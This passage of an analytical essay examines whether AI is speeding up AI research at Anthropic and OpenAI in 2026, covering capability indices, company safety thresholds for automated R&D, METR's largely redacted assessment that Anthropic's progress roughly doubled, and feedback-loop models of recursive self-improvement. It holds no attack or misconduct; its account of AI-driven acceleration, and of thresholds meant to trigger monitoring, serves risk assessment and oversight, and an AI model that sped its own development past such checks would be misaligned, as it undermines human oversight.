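A rough calculation supports his point about computing power. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI by Cunningham and colleagues' figures, and doubling training computing power with unchanged methods should add as much, so five times the computing power would add about 10 points. Six months of progress on Anthropic's index is about 8 points. A single large training run, which the company could not repeat every two months, could therefore account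 for the entire jump if model size is a fair guide to the computing power used and the two indices behave alike.

Benchmark tuning might also have contributed. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's, and Anthropic's models were best at these. Even without cheating, a company that trains its models for the work it cares about and then measures that work will see faster progress than a company that measures something else. Todd still preferred Anthropic's index for this dispute, because programming skills matter more for a feedback loop than difficult mathematics.

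Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who said that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic said it couldn't publish the details. The company had an interest in this answer, because a large enough acceleration caused by AI would cross a threshold in its safety policy.

Interviews of this kind may also miss part of AI's contribution. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and said models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reported that some researchers said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Even when a person comes up with an idea alone, AI can speed up the research, for example if an agent tests the idea in a day rather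 than a week.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which returned to the earlier trend. One would expect this after a single unusually large training run, but Opus 4.7 may also have been too far along in development to benefit from the new model. Todd proposed waiting for the next one or two major releases. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In November, METR, which had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimated that the rate was about twice its earlier level.

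Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at the public models could still see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he also allowed that part of the change in Anthropic's trend could come from catching up with OpenAI, since the two companies' best models were by then level on Epoch's index.

### The thresholds companies have set

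Anthropic and OpenAI have stated in advance how much acceleration they would treat as dangerous, which makes it harder to reinterpret the evidence later.

Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its AI progress, caused by AI. This excludes most of the weak evidence in the ranking. Eight times as much code would not count, and neither would a fourfold uplift on individual tasks, a single large jump, or a doubling that came from buying more computers. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was "well short" of the threshold. The Opus 5.5 card's finding of "at least 1.5 times" was closer, because it is compatible with a doubling. The card's estimate also leaves open whether AI caused the acceleration, which is the hardest part of the test for outsiders to check.

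Kwa objects that the threshold could be crossed very late. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI raised each researcher's output 3.5 times, then by Greenblatt's formula Anthropic's research would be running about five times as fast when AI's own contribution reached 2. By then, risks that depend on how fast models improve would have grown far more than the threshold suggests.

After METR's assessment in November, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. The company had not published its own assessment. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, promised a report within weeks on where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

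OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create entirely new routes. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. For self-improvement, the framework defines High as helping every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be achieving a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

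OpenAI's High threshold is therefore a level of uplift, which a company could reach while its rate of progress stayed constant. Its Critical threshold includes a measure of acceleration, but the factor is 5, compared with Anthropic's 2. A laboratory whose AI tripled the pace of research would pass Anthropic's threshold but might still be below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) announced on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra had, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not reach High.

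OpenAI based the assessment partly on five tests, which Mowshowitz lists. The model has to find out why a real experiment at OpenAI failed, write a faster kernel for one of the company's chips, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model on a given task, and compete in machine-learning contests. According to The Random Archivist's *2027* (2026), a newsletter that is far from a first-hand source, Astra cut training time by 43% in the small-model test and Sol cut it by 15%. If the figures are right, training ran 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.18 times as fast with Sol's.

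OpenAI also asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have its latest internal model or a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, and 27 chose the latest model. This question closely matches the definition of High. The answers are good evidence that the company's researchers find its models very useful, but they don't measure whether its progress is speeding up.

### What each view predicts

On the continuum view, a better tool or method raises the rate of progress, but the rate then levels off because other parts of research become the bottleneck or the next ideas are harder to find. It may rise again when somebody finds another method. On the break view, each generation of models speeds up the development of the next by more than the previous generation did, so the rate keeps rising.

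At first, it is hard to distinguish a one-time increase in the gain per generation from compounding growth. Suppose that staff and computing power are fixed, a new generation arrives every six months, and the first gains 7.5 points. The gain could then double once, or it could grow by a third with every generation.

| Points gained | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total after four | Total after five |
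|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rise that levels off | 7.5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| A rate that keeps rising | 7.5 | 10 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 23.7 | 48.6 | 72.3 |

After four generations, the company with the self-reinforcing loop is still four points behind. The difference shows only in the gains from one generation to the next, and a single unusual model, such as Mythos Preview, can shift those gains by several points. Two or three releases are therefore too few to settle the question.

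On an index like the ECI, multiplying computing power by the same factor each generation adds about the same number of points each time. A company could produce the lower row of the table without any help from AI if its spending on computers grew by a larger factor with every generation.

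## November 2026: an outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

An analyst who sees only a company's public scores can't tell whether its models are improving faster because of AI tools or because the company is buying more computers. Internal records can help separate the two, and in 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to many of its own. On 5 November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

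### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time and held about 15 interviews with employees. Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's text at length, lists the data Anthropic supplied, which included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, gains in training efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, lines of code and spending on AI agents. Some records attributed particular advances to particular employees.

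The interviews left out the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to hand over data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models. For those models, METR seems to have relied largely on scores Anthropic had produced.

Three of the unreleased models were new. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. They strongly affect the result because the newest points on a trend line have a large effect on its slope.

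Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Without payment from Anthropic, METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though it still needs the goodwill of AI companies to get access again. Two of Anthropic's specialists in measuring acceleration also collected data for METR, ran analyses and commented on its work. Their help let METR learn more than it could have alone, but it also gave Anthropic employees some influence over the evidence METR saw.

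In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

### A rate 1.9 times as high

METR estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, as analysts of the index found in April, the new rate is about 29. Anthropic would then have made roughly two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

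METR's overall judgement has a wider range. It thinks progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The narrower interval describes how precisely the scores determine the ratio of the two slopes if the method is sound, while the wider range also allows for the possibility that it isn't. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary.

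In April, one way of analysing the data had already given a factor of 1.9, but that result depended heavily on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. If that model had been a fluke and progress had then returned to its old pace, later models should have lowered the estimate, but they have not. Anthropic's figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz thinks these internal models rule out a single jump with no lasting change of pace. They are the best evidence against a fluke, but the public can't inspect them.

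Any such estimate depends on choices about where to put the break between the two periods, which models to count and how to fit the lines. METR tried alternatives and got factors from 1.1 to 2.9. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. But the range doesn't show how likely each result is, so it doesn't imply that 1.1 is as likely as 1.9.

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. If Anthropic now gains 29 points a year, a factor of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, and a factor of 1.4 implies about 21. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore come from how fast models were improving before October 2025 rather than how fast they are improving now.

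METR offers two explanations. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate the progress it was making, in which case 1.9 is too high. This resembles the argument in April that Anthropic had merely caught up, and METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. The second is that other companies may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did. Their scores would then exaggerate their progress, and the combined figure would be a poor guide to Anthropic's.

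The index also consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), republished by NewsBreak, reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" work in which success is harder to define. METR also says the acceleration could be underestimated, because some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently and the index had at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

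### Ruling out computing power

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was certainly growing, but it had also been growing before October 2025. Steady growth in computing power adds points at a steady rate, so computing power could have raised that rate only by growing faster.

Training compute would have had to grow much faster. At 4.5 points per doubling, the figure from Cunningham and colleagues, tripling training compute adds about 7 points. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 7 points a year this way and another 8 from better methods. To reach 29 points with methods improving at the same pace, compute would have to supply 21 points, which would take growth of about 25-fold in a year instead of threefold. METR had the company's records of training compute and would have been unlikely to miss an increase that large.

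This finding is one of the most solid in the assessment, but it covers only the computers that train the models. Researchers also need computers for experiments, and adding more of those computers could speed up the search for better methods without making the training runs larger.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, and AI would multiply that by about 1.7. METR called its estimate very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

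The reasoning rests partly on how long the acceleration has lasted. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it continued. I find this less convincing than it sounds. When companies began to train reasoning models in 2024, a method that people had devised kept progress faster for more than a year, and another such method could do the same. METR may well have had an answer to this, but Anthropic removed most of the argument for the 80% figure.

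METR also found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though they would have been consistent with many other answers too. In quick polls in October, which METR considered very weak evidence, users of the best internal model reported a 12-fold gain, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Even an accurate poll would leave the speed of the company's research very uncertain. A 12-fold uplift makes research 3.9 times as fast with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for research labour, but only 1.6 times as fast with the exponent of about 0.19 that follows from Anthropic's own remarks in April. This range covers most of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and extends above it, so the poll does little to narrow the estimate.

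Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, summarizing METR's findings, said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. On this evidence, Anthropic has recursive self-improvement in the loose sense but not the strict one, and that was enough to speed up research substantially.

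METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that a shortage of new methods, training compute, computing power for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its understanding of the possible limits had changed several times as more detailed information came in. Some reactions overstated the finding, which is consistent with progress continuing at a steady rate. METR's stronger claim, and the one that bears on the feedback loop, was that it had seen no strongly diminishing returns, which in its view created a significant risk of still faster acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks.

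### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

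Outsiders can still calculate a trend from the public models and check whether the published argument is consistent, but they can't recalculate the 1.9 with the internal models, follow the reasoning behind the 80%, or look for a bottleneck that METR missed.

McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

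The defence is plausible. A competitor could use a list of the methods that worked, or of the limits that turned out not to matter, to decide where to spend its money. But the defence would justify the same deletions whether the hidden evidence was strong or weak. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. Lawmakers could then have other experts check it without publishing the methods.

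### The August risk report

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to reach their upper limit and no longer registered further improvement, as Benzinga (2026) reported.

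METR had also read a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. The private version's central estimate was an acceleration factor just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

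So the public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference matters because a factor of two is also Anthropic's warning threshold. Rodriguez explains that, before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its internal AI development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

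Anthropic's language changed over the autumn. In the first week of November, it warned in its registration document for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with new safety and security measures and the company's own analysis.

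Cotra took no part in METR's project and saw only the published version. She bases her view that Anthropic has crossed the line on the July 2026 version of the company's policy, which by her account sets two conditions. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. The word "plausible" makes the second condition fairly easy to meet. Whether the first is met is less clear, because METR compared the present rate with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate in earlier years was higher than that average, the speedup would be smaller.

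### Who revised their forecasts

METR's researchers had thought such a clear acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends so much on computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, called a true fourfold uplift very unlikely but said that believing in one would radically shorten the writer's timelines.

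Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She mainly argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two.

1. Better methods are only one source of progress, and training compute is the other. If progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as they used to.
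2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't changed, research labour has to rise by the square of that figure, so between four- and ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the uplift has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

The first step agrees with the earlier arithmetic on Anthropic's index. If training compute still accounts for 7 points a year, better methods must now account for 22 instead of 8, nearly three times as many. The second step is much less certain, because nobody has established how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain and notes that it fits the staff's 12-fold estimate surprisingly well, but this agreement adds little support because the polls are such weak evidence.

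She explains that a tenfold uplift would be as if each researcher lived through ten working days for every day that passed outside, not as if each had become a team of ten. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this however many people it hired.

She then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Todd extended a different dataset, Anthropic's index of research automation, and got a less extreme result, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that research is plausibly almost fully automated by the end of the year. Such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first ones were.

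Others changed their minds very little. Mowshowitz had already made his major revisions, so he made only minor ones, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks. He was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier. The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed to the gap between public and internal models, without which he thought the acceleration would not be visible.

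Naam remained sceptical for another reason, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google actually use AI show far less ability than benchmarks suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts had implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published figures of the same quality, so his evidence doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. It does strengthen METR's warning that faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to other work.

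### One doubling and the two views

If METR is right, progress at Anthropic has sped up, mostly because of AI. This acceleration would count against any version of the continuum view in which AI tools leave the pace of research roughly unchanged. But the continuum view is compatible with a single rise in pace that levels off.

METR's main figure can't show whether the rise is levelling off, because it compares the average slopes of two periods. The factor would be 1.9 whether the rate since October 2025 had been a constant 29 points a year or had climbed steadily from 25 to 33. The published estimates rose during the autumn, from 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9, as one would expect if the newest models lay above the line. But the 1.5 was only a lower limit, and all three values fall within METR's confidence interval.

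A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can also double the rate of progress permanently. Suppose that hiring and new computers would by themselves produce 1 unit of improvement a year, and that each unit of improvement leads to another half unit through better AI tools. That half leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on, for a total of 2 units. In Yudkowsky's terms, *k* is 0.5 here. In general, the rate settles at 1 / (1 − *k*) times its old value.

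| Rate of progress settles at | Value of *k* |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old rate | 0.23 |
| 2 times | 0.50 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 0.90 |

METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3, is therefore compatible with a *k* well below the threshold of one. If only better methods feed back and they now improve nearly three times as fast, *k* is about 0.64. In every row, the gain lasts only while the company keeps adding staff and computers at its usual pace. If it stopped adding them, progress would gradually slow.

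The same measurement is compatible with a loop above the threshold, where *k* is greater than one and the rate keeps rising. The rate would have to pass through a doubling on the way up, so one measurement of a doubling can't show whether it has settled there or is still rising.

Another rough test is to compare Anthropic's uplift with the threshold Cunningham and colleagues estimated for the loop, about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. If Anthropic's models gained 29 points in a year while its researchers went from no uplift to Cotra's tenfold, research effort grew by about 8% a point. The staff's 12-fold estimate gives about 9%. Both figures are a little over half the threshold, and they would be lower if they accounted for the limits that computing power places on research. With the economists' fastest estimate of past algorithmic progress, however, the threshold falls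 to about 7%, and both figures would exceed it.

*k* can also change if AI takes over the tasks that people still do, which in 2026 are mainly matters of judgement. METR tested models on some of these tasks soon afterwards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the results for public models. Models were still improving exponentially on some tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. They did worse at designing new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of their designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

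Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work, and he welcomed the broader tests. Designing an evaluation is part of AI research, so the poor results are direct evidence of a task that still slows recursive self-improvement. The results cover publicly available models. Anthropic's Model 4 may be better at such work, but Anthropic has published nothing that would let outsiders check.
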